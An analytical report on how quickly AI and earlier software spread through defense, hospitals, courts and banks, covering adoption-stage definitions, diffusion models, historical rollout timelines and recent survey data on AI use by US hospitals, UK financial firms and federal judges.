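# How Fast AI Spreads in Defense, Hospitals, Courts and Banks, and What Predicts the Speed

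## What counts as adoption, and what makes an institution conservative

Defense ministries, hospitals, courts and banks have a reputation for adopting new technology slowly. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now spreading through all four. In the 1940s, sociologists studying Iowa farmers and hybrid seed corn were already asking how fast a new technology spreads and why it spreads faster in one place than in another.

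How fast AI appears to spread depends on what counts as adoption. A hospital can truthfully report in a survey that it uses AI because one department drafts visit notes with it, even if no AI system there is allowed to order a test, change a dose or send a letter without a person's approval.

### Four features

A conservative institution is one that changes its tools slowly because errors have serious consequences, outsiders must approve changes, budgets are fixed in advance, and old systems are hard to replace.

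Errors can do serious harm in all four settings. A wrong target kills bystanders, a wrong dose harms a patient, an invented precedent can lose a litigant the case, and a faulty credit model loses a bank money and gets it into trouble with its regulator. Outsiders also constrain all four. Legislators vote on weapons programs, device regulators clear much diagnostic software, appeal courts and rules committees limit how judges may work, and supervisors examine the models behind bank lending. Their budgets work differently. Legislatures vote defense and court money in advance, hospitals depend heavily on prices that insurers and governments set, and a bank's board can move money in the middle of the year. All four also rely on older systems. Military aircraft and command networks serve for decades, hospitals run on an electronic health record (EHR, the software that stores patient records and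 lets clinicians place orders), courts use case-management software that can differ from one courthouse to the next, and many banks still keep accounts on decades-old mainframe programs.

Banks fit the definition of a conservative institution least well, because they compete for customers and control their own budgets. Courts do neither, so a court that never buys a transcription tool doesn't lose cases to the court in the next county.

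The evidence that competition speeds adoption at banks is thin. *Diffusion of Innovations in Service Organizations* (Greenhalgh, Robert and colleagues, 2004), a review of research mostly from health care, conducted for the UK Department of Health, found only limited evidence that competition has a small positive effect. It also found that structural traits such as size, specialization and spare resources together explain less than 15 percent of the variation in innovativeness among comparable organizations. So the four features identify a group of institutions, but they probably won't explain why one hospital in the group is years ahead of another.

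Individuals also bear the consequences of an error. Greenhalgh and colleagues grade as strong the evidence that people avoid an innovation whose uncertain outcome looks risky to them personally. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reports similar concerns from 16 interviews across medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. One interviewee from medicine said that clinicians who carry the liability and pay for the insurance do not want instructions from an algorithm unless someone takes the liability away. An interviewee from law thought that judges who may later run for office worry that an AI-assisted mistake could hurt them politically. Only two of the 16 interviewees came from law and none from defense or banking, so the interviews illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

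### Five stages

Adoption runs through five stages:

1. Pilot: a limited number of staff try the tool for a limited time.
2. Authorized use: the office responsible for safety, security or legal compliance approves the tool for real work.
3. Deployment: the tool is live, and the intended staff can open it in the course of their work.
4. Routine use: the intended staff use it as a normal part of daily or weekly work.
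5. Delegated authority: the system may act without a person approving each action.

An adoption share is the percentage of a stated group (hospitals, firms, judges) that has reached a stated stage of adoption. The number means little unless both are given.

Suppose a hospital with 500 clinicians has bought ambient documentation, software that records a clinical visit and drafts the note for the clinician to check. The software is live for 300 clinicians, and 200 use it every week. A survey of ten identical hospitals would find 100% adoption if it counted hospitals that have deployed AI, and 40% if it counted clinicians who use it routinely. It would find 0% if it counted delegated authority, whether by hospital or by clinician, because no draft enters a patient's record until a clinician signs it. A vendor could also fairly advertise 67%, by dividing the 200 users by the 300 clinicians with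 access.

Real scales are loose in the same way. The Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society, an industry body, rates hospitals' electronic health records from stage 0 to stage 7. *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* (Kharrazi, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2018) describes stage 3 as requiring electronic clinical documentation in at least one inpatient service, and stage 6 as requiring full physician documentation in at least one inpatient area. A hospital with twenty wards can therefore meet the stage 6 documentation requirement in just one of them.

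Deploying an AI tool does not guarantee that people will use it routinely. Yu and Talwalkar distinguish an organization's choice to procure an AI tool from a professional's voluntary choice to consult it consistently, and they note that much earlier research studied only the organization's choice. Greenhalgh and colleagues report moderate, indirect evidence that an order from above can make people more likely to start using an innovation but less likely to make it part of their routine.

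Institutions also do not move through the five stages in a steady sequence. Most of the studies in that review describe organizations moving back and forth between starting, developing and implementing, with shocks and setbacks. A hospital can withdraw a tool it has deployed. Staff can also routinely use a chatbot that nobody authorized, and that use will not show up in a survey of managers.

### The S-shaped curve

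The share of adopters plotted against time usually looks like a stretched S, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. James Dearing, in *Diffusion of innovations*, attributes the steep part to informal opinion leaders, who talk about the innovation and let others watch them use it. Growth slows at the end because few non-adopters remain.

The usual formula for the curve is the logistic:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

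A(t) is the adoption share at time t. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is, and t0 is the midpoint, the date when adoption reaches half of K and grows fastest. The constant e is about 2.718. While adoption is far below the ceiling, it multiplies by about e^r each year, so an r of 0.4 means early growth of roughly 49% a year.

To find when adoption reaches some fraction f of the ceiling, set A(t) equal to fK and solve for t:

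t = t0 + (1/r) × ln(f / (1 − f))

The ten-to-ninety time is the number of years an adoption share takes to rise from 10% to 90%. The logarithm is ln 9 at f = 0.9 and −ln 9 at f = 0.1, so subtracting the earlier date from the later one cancels the midpoint and leaves 2 ln 9 / r, or about 4.39/r. That is about 11 years when r is 0.4 and 22 years when r is 0.2.

Levinson (2026), in *The 'b's' Knees*, calls 10% to 90% the standard convention for the duration of diffusion but shows that other common rules for dating the "rapid growth" phase amount to narrower windows on the same curve. One of them runs from 21% to 79% of the ceiling. On a curve with an r of 0.4, that rule gives 6.6 years and the 10% to 90% rule gives 11, so a reader could mistake a difference between rules for a difference in adoption speed.

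These percentages are also shares of K, so the derivation gives the time from 10% to 90% of all institutions only when K is 100%. If 5% of hospitals will never adopt, the same r of 0.4 gives 12.6 years. If 20% never will, adoption never reaches 90%, so there is no ten-to-ninety time to calculate.

The measure also leaves out the years before adoption reaches 10%. On the same curve with a ceiling of 100%, going from 1% to 10% takes six years. For an institution that spends a long time on pilots and approvals, this early period may matter most.

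The logistic doesn't explain why anyone adopts. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, proposed a simple explanation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested his model of first purchases on data for eleven household products. In the Bass model, the chance that a remaining non-adopter adopts in a given period is p + q × (A/K). Here p measures outside influence, such as advertising for household products or a subsidy or legal mandate for hospitals, which acts regardless of how many others have adopted. The number q measures imitation, whose effect grows with A/K, the share that has already adopted. When p is zero, the model becomes the logistic, with r equal to q.

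The distinction between outside influence and imitation is useful for conservative institutions because a legislature can raise p in one vote, while imitation depends on peers adopting first. Kharrazi and colleagues fitted a version of the model to US hospitals and found that outside influence was stronger at the lower stages of the EHR scale, while imitation was stronger at stages 4 and 5. Greenhalgh and colleagues found that networks of organizations promote an innovation only once members see it as the norm, and that before then the same networks can discourage members from adopting it. A model with one fixed, positive q cannot represent this negative effect.

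Everett Rogers, whose 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations* popularized the field, grouped adopters by when they adopt. JoVE's *Diffusion of Innovation*, a short teaching text, gives the size of each group: innovators are the first 2.5%, early adopters the next 13.5%, the early majority 34%, the late majority 34% and laggards the last 16%. The labels are useful for describing an adoption curve after the fact, but using them to explain it is circular, since a court is a laggard only because it adopted late. Greenhalgh and colleagues go further, arguing that researchers have widely misused the categories as explanatory variables and that there is little empirical support for them.

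### Four predictors, and a trap

A predictor is useful only if someone who didn't know the outcome could have recorded it, with a date, before adoption happened. Researchers and officials commonly propose four predictors.

A crisis is a sudden shock that makes waiting more harmful or suspends the usual rules. An observer can date it from an emergency declaration, the outbreak of a war or an order that waives a regulation. Greenhalgh and colleagues found moderate evidence that an innovation does better where staff think the present situation intolerable, but such discontent is not a crisis, because it can last for years without any shock.

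Integration is a new tool's connection to the software and workflow that staff already use. Researchers can assess it in advance by checking whether a working link to the hospital's EHR or the bank's ledger existed on a given date, and whether staff must open a second program. A user's later remark that the tool "fits well" does not count, because people tend to say that about tools they are used to. Several of Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees in medicine and the public sector named poor integration as a significant barrier.

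A budget line is money set aside for a named purpose, such as a subsidy, a reimbursement code or an appropriation. In US defense the strongest form is the program of record, which has its own place in the multi-year budget and a responsible office. A budget line is the easiest of the four to observe because the amount and date are usually written down. It also has the best support in the 2004 review, which grades the evidence for dedicated, continuing funding as strong and direct.

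A champion is a person inside an institution who promotes a tool beyond the duties of the job and has the standing to influence others. *The effectiveness of champions in implementing innovations in health care* (Santos, Graham and colleagues, 2022) uses a wider definition that includes people whom managers appoint to the role. Of the 35 studies it reviewed, 71% recorded only whether a champion was present, not what the person did or how much standing they had. We count a champion as a predictor only if we can identify the person and their post and find a record that they advocated for the tool before the decision.

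Adoption can cause the factors that appear to predict it. Suppose a radiology department's pilot goes well and the hospital then gives the tool its own budget line. A researcher who later finds that the departments with budget lines are the ones using AI may conclude that money drives adoption, when in this case adoption brought the money. The problem is worse for champions, because senior people attach themselves to projects that are already succeeding. Interviewees can also nearly always name a champion for a past success, while few researchers look for the champions of failed tools. Integration is open to the same doubt, since vendors first build connections for products that customers already want, while external shocks are the least likely to be a result of adoption.

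Knowing whether the budget line or the adoption came first helps, but it doesn't settle which caused the other, because staff who expect a subsidy may start early. A third factor, such as a hospital's wealth, can also produce both. Santos and colleagues report that five of the seven studies that looked at uptake by whole organizations found more of it where there were champions. They still conclude that the causal relationship is unproven and call for experiments.

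### What each kind of evidence can show

Historical records of earlier software cover decades and sometimes the whole S-curve. They can supply a reference class, a set of similar past cases that gives a starting estimate. They make it hard to separate causes, since subsidies and cheaper computers often arrived in the same years. Surveys show how far adoption has spread across many institutions at once, but the results depend on who answers and how the question defines "use". Embarrassment can also distort the answers. One legal interviewee told Yu and Talwalkar that it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work.

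Comparing adopters with non-adopters shows which traits go along with adoption, but reverse causation does the most damage in these comparisons. Natural experiments give better evidence of cause. They arise when a law funds some institutions but not others for reasons unrelated to how much they want the tool. Researchers then often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the group exposed to the policy with the change in the unexposed group. The estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed in parallel without the policy. Before-and-after studies of a crisis often lack a comparison group, so their estimates include the effects of whatever else changed in the same months.

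Case histories can show the order of events inside one institution, including who asked for the money and who objected, but authors tend to choose cases that became famous. Usage records, the logs that software keeps as people work, come closest to measuring routine use and delegated authority directly. They can show how many clinicians opened a draft in a given week and whether a person approved each action, but vendors and institutions own the logs and decide what to publish.

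## The historical record: how long earlier software took

The US federal courts' electronic filing system, the criminal case system in England and Wales, and the US military's health record each took roughly nine to thirteen years to reach nearly every site, counting from a prototype, project start or contract. Adoption by hospitals and banks is harder to date because no single office ordered all of them to adopt anything.

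### Hospitals and the electronic health record

US hospitals have the fullest adoption series. The American Hospital Association has surveyed them about their EHRs since 2008, in partnership with the federal health IT office now called the Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy (ASTP). These shares of non-federal acute care hospitals come from ASTP's *Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems among U.S. Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals* (2016):

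| Year | At least a basic EHR | Certified EHR |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9.4% | no figure |
| 2009 | 12.2% | no figure |
| 2010 | 15.6% | no figure |
| 2011 | 27.6% | 71.9% |
| 2012 | 44.4% | 85.2% |
| 2013 | 59.4% | 94.0% |
| 2014 | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| 2015 | 83.8% | 96.0% |

The two columns count different stages of adoption. A hospital has a basic EHR once ten core functions, including clinicians' notes, each work in at least one unit. It has a certified EHR once it holds a product that meets the health department's requirements or has an enforceable right to use one, so it could qualify before any staff had used the system. In 2011 the gap between the two was 44 percentage points. A stricter measure, the comprehensive EHR, requires a longer list of functions in every unit, and only 40% of hospitals met it in 2015.

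The basic series passed 10% between the 2008 and 2009 surveys and 50% between the 2012 and 2013 surveys. It had not reached 90% by 2015, but we can estimate its ten-to-ninety time with the logistic formula. If the ceiling is 100%, ln(A / (1 − A)) rises by r each year. It rose from −2.27 in 2008 to 1.64 in 2015, so r is about 0.56 and the ten-to-ninety time is just under eight years.

Adoption sped up during the period that average covers. From 2008 to 2010, r was about 0.29, which implies a ten-to-ninety time of 15 years. From 2010 to 2015, r was about 0.67, which implies less than seven years. Congress approved subsidies for EHRs in 2009, and the natural experiments address how much of the speedup the subsidies caused.

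The survey has weaknesses. Only 56% of hospitals answered the 2015 round, and ASTP weighted the answers to correct for those that didn't. Usually one person, often the chief information officer, answered for the whole hospital. The total also doesn't show that some types of hospital lagged. In 2015, 55% of children's hospitals and 15% of psychiatric hospitals had a basic EHR.

The ASTP series also begins late. *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Forman and colleagues, 2012) uses an industry database that tracks the separate parts of a hospital record system. Many hospitals already had some of the older parts in the 1990s: a shared database of patient information, decision support and electronic order entry. By 2009, between 75% and 85% of hospitals had each of these, while 12% had a basic EHR by ASTP's measure. The ten-to-ninety time of eight years for hospitals therefore leaves out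 more than a decade in which they were buying the parts.

### Why early adopters saw costs rise

Hospitals that waited had a financial reason. Dranove, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein linked that database to hospitals' cost reports to Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, covering 1996 to 2009. Their regressions, which include between 2,217 and 3,653 hospitals, estimate how much a hospital's cost per admission changed after it adopted, relative to its own past and to the average change across hospitals each year.

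Costs rose on average, by 1.9% in the first year for advanced systems, in which physicians enter orders or write notes on the computer. Later changes in cost depended on the hospital's location. The economists compared hospitals in counties in the top quarter for share of firms that make IT or are in industries that use it heavily with hospitals elsewhere. They used this share as a stand-in for how easily a hospital could hire technical help.

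| Change in cost per admission, from three years after adoption | Counties with many IT-heavy firms | Other counties |
|---|---|---|
| Basic system | −3.4% | +1.3% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Advanced system | −2.2% (marginally significant) | +3.8% |

"Basic" is looser here than in the ASTP series: one of the three older parts is enough.

Dranove and colleagues explain the pattern with "co-invention", the work of adapting the software and the organization to each other after installation. Staff discover problems only once they use the system. For example, one department needs every field on the screen, while a satellite clinic rarely does. The hospital then has to change the software, retrain staff and reassign tasks. It pays for this work early, and the savings come later, if at all. Hospitals with more in-house software experience had a smaller initial rise in costs with advanced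 systems, by 2.5% to 3.9% for each standard deviation of experience. That advantage faded after three years, perhaps because the other hospitals had hired help by then.

Costs in the two groups of counties followed similar paths before adoption, which is some evidence that the location effect is causal. The economists also tried to isolate adoption that had nothing to do with a hospital's own expected costs, using adoption by related hospitals in other markets and distance to the nearest vendor. Those results point the same way but are only marginally significant for basic systems and not significant for advanced ones. The cost measure generally excludes physicians' salaries, so it probably misses much of the time that doctors lost.

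A hospital manager who asked around in 2005 would have heard from some peers whose costs were still higher than before they adopted. Dranove and colleagues suggest that the lack of consistent evidence of savings may partly explain the slow spread. This lack of evidence would also weaken the imitation effect in the Bass model while few hospitals had adopted.

### Courts: a fast system and a slow one

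Lawyers file documents in US federal courts through CM/ECF (Case Management/Electronic Case Files), which the courts also use to keep their records. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Case Management/Electronic Case Files* (2005), a small team delivered the prototype in November 1995 to a federal court in Ohio that was overwhelmed by paper from maritime asbestos cases. James Apple's *Electronic Filing Comes to State and Federal Courts* (1996) dates the first electronic filing to January 3, 1996.

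By 2000, 14 pilot courts had the federal judiciary's electronic case filing system, CM/ECF, about 7% of the 188 district and bankruptcy courts. The national rollout reached bankruptcy courts in early 2001 and district courts in May 2002, according to the judiciary's fact sheet *Case Management/Electronic Case Files (CM/ECF)* (2008). By November 2005 the system was live in 175 of the 188 courts, or 93%. These trial courts therefore went from 10% to 90% in four or five years, after about five years of prototypes and pilots. They probably reached 50% around 2003, though the published counts don't cover that point. By June 2008 the share was 99%, counting appeals courts as well.

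Those shares measure deployment, and lawyers' use lagged behind it. In late 2005, 400,000 lawyers had registered, but only half had ever filed electronically. In many district courts, lawyers made 40% of the docket entries and court staff made the rest.

Replacing the system has gone less well than installing it. 18F, a technology consultancy inside the US government, found that a major upgrade was still unfinished about 14 years after it began.

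England and Wales had a much harder time with criminal cases. The courts service (HMCTS) and the Crown Prosecution Service began a project called Common Platform in 2012 and expected it to be in place nationally by March 2018. The first court, in Derby, went live in September 2020. The National Audit Office's *Progress on the courts and tribunals reform programme* (2023) reports that national rollout began in March 2021 and that just under half of criminal courts had the system by that August, when HMCTS paused the rollout for seven months because the system was slow and unstable. It puts the share at 76% in November 2022. HMCTS's *Completing Reform* (2024) reports that the system was operational in every criminal court in February 2024.

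Common Platform took eight years to reach its first court, but at most about three years to go from 10% to 90% of courts. Courts counted as "operational" could still be using a good deal of older software. In November 2022 courts entered only 62% of new cases on Common Platform, and in 2024 HMCTS decided to keep the Crown Court's existing document system because users said it worked well.

Common Platform was part of a larger reform program that launched in 2016. The program was meant to last four years but lasted nine, closing in March 2025. When HMCTS raised the budget by about 10% in 2021, it attributed 60% of the reasons to earlier underestimates of complexity, functionality or time, and 3% to delays from the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic delayed the rollout to the first courts but sped up the adoption of remote hearings. The National Audit Office warned that HMCTS classed a project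 as complete when it judged the service good enough, even if it had not built everything planned.

### Banks: quick at the counter, slow in the basement

In June 1967, Barclays opened what is usually considered the world's first cash machine, at a branch in Enfield, north London. The figures quoted for the spread of cash machines are mostly counts of machines, which cannot be converted into a share of banks or customers.

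Online banking is easier to date. Wells Fargo let customers see their accounts on the web in 1995. Pew Research Center estimated from surveys that about 14 million Americans banked online in 2000 and 37 million in 2002, so the share of US adults reached 10% around 2001. It was about a quarter in late 2004 and 51% in 2013. Because these are shares of people, they depend on who had an internet connection as well as on what banks offered.

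A bank's core system is the ledger that records balances and posts transactions. No official series counts how many banks have replaced theirs, so there are no 10%, 50% or 90% adoption figures to report, only individual cases. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia began replacing its core in 2008 and planned to spend four years and A$580 million. It took about five years and more than A$1 billion. In Britain, TSB moved about five million customers to a new platform over one weekend in April 2018, three years after a Spanish bank bought it. Many customers lost access to their accounts, some for weeks, and regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. Failures like this probably make banks reluctant to replace a ledger that works.

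### Defense: one delivery, one failure and an average

MHS GENESIS is the US military's electronic health record, a commercial product adapted for the Defense Department. The department awarded the contract in July 2015. According to the Military Health System (2024), the rollout began in the Pacific Northwest on February 7, 2017, and reached its last site, in North Chicago, on March 9, 2024. The first site came 19 months after the contract, and the last came a little over seven years after the first.

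Stars and Stripes, the newspaper for US forces, reported that 75% of military hospitals and clinics had the system in what appears to have been early 2023. The announcements don't give dates for the 10% and 50% points. The definition of a site also varies. MOAA, an association of military officers, counts 138 treatment facilities and clinics, while DVIDS, the military's media service, counts more than 3,000 hospitals and clinics. The Department of Veterans Affairs chose a version of the same record for its 172 medical centers, but its rollout was still on hold in April 2024, when the military had finished.

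OCX, the ground control software for GPS satellites, had been in development for more than 13 years and had cost more than $7 billion when the Air Force's head of acquisition recommended canceling it in late 2025. The department had not decided by March 2026, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. GAO had warned in 2019 that the program wasn't taking in users' feedback and that unresolved problems were piling up.

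The same assessment covers 75 major defense programs, most of them aircraft, ships, missiles and satellites. The 43 that had delivered a first usable capability took an average of 11 years (132 months). Another 17 had not yet delivered and expected to take an average of 12.4 years (149 months). GAO's headline figure of just over 12 years matches the second group, while the average across both groups is about 11.4 years. These figures count only the time until some units receive the system in its minimum usable form. MHS GENESIS reached the equivalent point in 2017, seven years before its rollout ended.

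### Where the years went

Writing requirements took longest when the designers tried to settle everything at once. HMCTS and the prosecutors chose a single shared system for Common Platform although they had recognized it as the riskiest option, and the team didn't at first understand what the prosecutors needed. By 2017 they were cutting the scope. In 2018 the project board recommended linking two separate systems instead, but ministers refused. In 2021 the board went ahead with the change, and HMCTS wrote off £22.5 million of work. HMCTS and the prosecutors had ruled out a similar design at the start without fully appraising it.

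CM/ECF took the opposite approach. *Insights to Building a Successful E-Filing Case Management Service* (Greenwood and Bockweg, 2012), written by the project's managers, describes an early staff of five who built a working system for one court and then added to it. User committees had to separate needs from wants. The pilots handled civil and bankruptcy cases, which had high volumes and modest legal obstacles, for several years before taking on criminal cases. Greenwood and Bockweg are assessing their own project, but the rollout dates support their account.

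The records contain less about procurement. The MHS GENESIS timeline starts at the contract, so it includes the 19 months that followed but not the time spent choosing a supplier. Budget rules can slow a project even when it has money left. By December 2022 HMCTS had spent £1.1 billion of its £1.3 billion budget, but it could use only £120 million of the remainder because unspent money from earlier years did not carry over automatically. The US courts could avoid this problem because Congress let them charge for public access to court records and put the revenue back into the system.

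None of these timelines shows separately how long security approval took. The Defense Department requires every acquisition program to go through repeated cybersecurity testing, and its guidebook sets out six phases that end with a simulated attack on a unit using the system. That work overlaps with development, so the totals include it. Security requirements can also limit who gets the software. Defendants without a lawyer in England and Wales still receive their case papers on paper, because HMCTS could not give them access to Common Platform with the necessary safeguards.

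A US federal court needed about 10 months to install CM/ECF, the courts' electronic case-filing system, test it, convert its old records and train its staff. At that rate, installing it in 188 courts one after another would have taken more than 150 years, so the Administrative Office ran the installations in parallel. About 161 courts went live between January 2001 and November 2005, or 2.8 a month. At 10 months each, nearly 30 were in progress at any time. The supply of people who could help probably limited the pace. Each new court got a mentor from a court that had already switched, so every court that finished added to that supply.

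HMCTS shortened the same steps, which caused problems. It relied at first on self-guided online training, then had to add more training and live support. It decided to roll out the system nationally after only partly evaluating one early site. Courts left their existing cases on the old systems, which avoided some migration but meant running old and new side by side. Between March and October 2022, HMCTS logged 231 critical incidents. It also discovered that the system had failed to send 3,011 notifications to other agencies, and in 35 cases someone who should have been fitted with an electronic tag was not.

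### The four timelines and their limits

| Software | What the share counts | First use | Official start | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals: basic EHR | US hospitals with ten functions in at least one unit | Parts in use by the 1990s | Subsidies voted 2009 | 2008–09 | 2012–13 | Not by 2015 (84%) |
| Courts: CM/ECF | US district and bankruptcy courts live | January 1996 | Prototype 1995, national rollout 2000–01 | About 2001 | No figure, probably 2003 | 2005 |
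| Courts: Common Platform | Criminal courts live, England and Wales | September 2020 | 2012 | First half of 2021 | 2022 | Between November 2022 and February 2024 |
| Banks: cash machines | No usable share | 1967 | None | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Banks: online banking | US adults who use it | 1995 | None | About 2001 | About 2013 | No figure |
| Banks: core replacement | No series | Varies by bank | None | No figure | No figure | No figure |
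| Defense: MHS GENESIS | Military hospitals and clinics live | February 2017 | Contract July 2015 | No figure | No figure | Between early 2023 and March 2024 |

Almost every row describes software that survived. If the Defense Department drops OCX, the program will never have a 10% date, and a forecast that averages only finished systems will predict the next one too early. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) concludes that since 1990 the most expensive weapon programs have wasted billions of dollars and often failed to deliver anything usable. GAO's delivery averages also omit 15 of the 75 programs, which either have no delivery date to report or keep it classified.

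The time adoption took also depends on the starting date chosen. CM/ECF reached 90% of trial courts about ten years after its first prototype, but under five years after its national rollout began. Counting from 1975, the date of the federal courts' first big automation project, a criminal case system called Courtran, the courts took 30 years. Common Platform's start could be dated to 2012 or 2020. A forecast for AI likewise depends on whether the count starts with the first pilot, the first budget or the first approved product.

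Software that customers see spreads faster than the internal software behind it, as the County Court in England and Wales shows. *Update on the HMCTS Reform Programme* (Goodwin, 2025), a letter from the head of the courts service to a parliamentary committee, reported in March 2025 that people could start about 87% of cases online, most of them through older websites. Staff and judges could handle only about half of the court's workload entirely digitally. A planned service for housing cases would raise that to 61% and leave the rest on paper. Many claims that begin online still end up in a paper file at a local court once somebody disputes them.

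## National surveys: how far AI had spread by 2026

US hospitals and UK financial firms answer national surveys about AI every year or two. US federal judges have answered one survey based on a random sample. No defense ministry appears to have published anything comparable, so the best figures for the US military are user counts that officials announce.

### Hospitals and generative AI

The American Hospital Association's IT survey, which supplied the EHR series, now also covers AI. As before, one person answers for each hospital, and analysts weight the answers to correct for hospitals that don't reply. The questions separate predictive AI, which outputs a risk score or classification such as a sepsis warning, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

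The 2023 and 2024 figures for predictive AI come from Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. The 2024 figure for generative AI comes from Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. All the 2025 figures come from Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. Each analysis covers between 2,080 and 2,425 hospitals.

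| Survey year | Tools counted | Predictive AI | Generative AI | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | In the EHR or an app opened from it | 66% | no figure | 58% |
| 2024 | Predictive: as in 2023. Generative: integrated with the EHR | 71% | 31.5% | 51% |
| 2025 | Integrated with the EHR | 57% | 61% | 55% |
| 2025 | Not integrated with the EHR | 57% | 68% | 55% |
| 2025 | Either | 69% | 77% | 55% |

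The 2025 article's text in one place gives 66% as the share of hospitals using predictive AI of either kind. In its tables, that share is 69%, and 66% is the share using both predictive and generative AI.

Generative AI spread quickly on any of these measures, though less quickly than the headline figure suggests. In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals had started using generative AI integrated with the EHR and another 24.7% expected to start within a year, which implied about 56% by 2025. The actual 2025 figure for integrated tools was 61%, just under double the 2024 rate and about five points above what hospitals had projected. Richwine and colleagues describe 2025 use as more than double the 2024 rate and far above projections because they use the 77% figure, which is 21 points above the projection but also includes tools that aren't integrated with the EHR.

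Basic EHRs made a similar climb in two years, from 27.6% of hospitals in 2011 to 59.4% in 2013, supported by large federal subsidies. The comparison favors AI, though, because a hospital needed ten working functions to count as having a basic EHR but needs only one AI tool to count here.

For most hospitals that one tool is ambient documentation, which 73% reported using in 2025. Other generative uses were much less common: 45% of hospitals used AI to suggest billing codes, 42% to write messages to patients, 34% to write discharge summaries and 26% to summarize a patient's chart when care moved elsewhere. Hospitals reported the uses they were "currently applying" AI to, so a hospital with only a pilot in one clinic would count toward the 73%.

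### Why predictive AI seems to fall

The reported share of hospitals with predictive AI in the EHR fell from 71% in 2024 to 57% in 2025. It's unlikely that one hospital in seven switched its models off. Neither team of analysts discusses the drop, but differences in the questionnaires and counting rules may explain it.

About two and a half points of the 14-point drop come from how the studies treated hospitals that answered "don't know". Chang and colleagues left them out, while Everson and colleagues and Richwine and colleagues kept them in. Everson and colleagues found that 52.3% of hospitals had machine-learning models in the EHR and another 16.2% had only simpler statistical models there, for a total of 68.5%.

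The wording probably matters more. In 2023 and 2024 the association asked about models that display their output in the EHR or in an app embedded in it or launched from it. In 2025 it asked separately about AI integrated into the EHR and AI not integrated into it. A sepsis score in a separate app that a nurse opens from the patient's record clearly counted in 2024. In 2025 the person filling in the form had to decide whether the app was "integrated", and some will have decided that it wasn't. In 2025, 69% of hospitals had predictive AI of either kind, almost the same as the 68.5% in 2024.

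The match is imperfect because the 69% also includes tools with no link to the record. In 2024, 7.8% of hospitals had only tools that they did not describe as integrated. Including them raises the 2024 figure to about 76%, so part of the fall reappears.

Answers about specific uses suggest that this remainder mostly reflects inconsistency in how hospitals filled in the surveys. In 2025, 1,622 hospitals said they used AI to predict inpatients' health risks, but only 1,605 said they used predictive AI at all. The share of all hospitals using AI to predict inpatient risks was roughly 65% in 2024 (about 92% of those with predictive AI) and 70% in 2025. Overall use of predictive AI most likely stayed about level between the two surveys.

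A change of wording shifted a national adoption share by perhaps ten points, twice the growth the same survey had recorded the year before. This is a reason to be cautious about the rest of the evidence too.

### UK financial firms

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the two main UK financial regulators, published their fourth survey of AI use, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, on October 26, 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022.

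The respondents include insurers, investment firms and other financial companies, so the 86% figure is not for banks alone. It also counts any use of AI in a firm, from a fraud model that has run for years to a chatbot that a few staff are testing.

The regulators caution that the surveys differ in who answered and what they covered, which limits comparison between years. For example, if every large firm and 40% of small firms used AI, a survey would find 58% of respondents using it if 30% of them were large firms, and 86% if 77% were. The mix of respondents is unlikely to have shifted that much, so AI use in finance almost certainly grew, but the three percentages can't show by how much.

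Only 105 of the 196 firms completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions). Of those 105, 80% (about 84 firms) had deployed agents, nearly all with limited autonomy. If none of the other 91 firms had an agent, the share among all 196 would be 43%. The actual share is likely below 80%, because firms with more AI probably had more reason to finish the long questionnaire.

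The regulators counted AI systems as well as firms. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems that firms reported, and about 31% of all systems were in operations and IT. These shares describe what firms have built or bought, and they count a system with ten users the same as one with ten thousand.

### Judges and courts

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of US federal judges, whereas most surveys of judges rely on whoever replies to an open invitation. The team, based mostly at Northwestern University, listed all 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges and drew a sample of 502, with each type of judge represented in proportion. They emailed the sample a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 judges (22.3%) answered. Bankruptcy judges had the highest response rate, at 33.7%, while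 only six appeals judges replied.

In the main question, the researchers asked judges how often they used each of twelve AI tools at work, including ChatGPT and the AI features of the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis. They classed each judge by the tool that judge used most.

| How often | Share of responding judges |
|---|---|
| Daily or weekly | 22.4% |
| Monthly | 19.6% |
| Rarely | 19.6% |
| Never | 38.4% |

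In this survey, 61.6% of judges had used AI in their work, but nearly a third of those users said they used it rarely. Routine use was closer to 22.4%, or about 25 of the 112 judges. Judges used the legal databases' tools more than general chatbots. Legal research was the most common purpose (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%).

Authorization of AI does not closely match its use. About a third of judges permit AI in chambers, 20.4% formally prohibit it, and 24.1% have no official policy. Nearly half (45.5%) said that the court administration had offered no training. In written comments, one judge said they would have to think seriously about resigning if they published an opinion with invented citations. Another had heard of a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified.

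The margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, and it covers only random sampling error. The researchers also chose not to define AI, so a judge might not have counted an AI summary inside Westlaw, although naming the tools will have reduced that problem.

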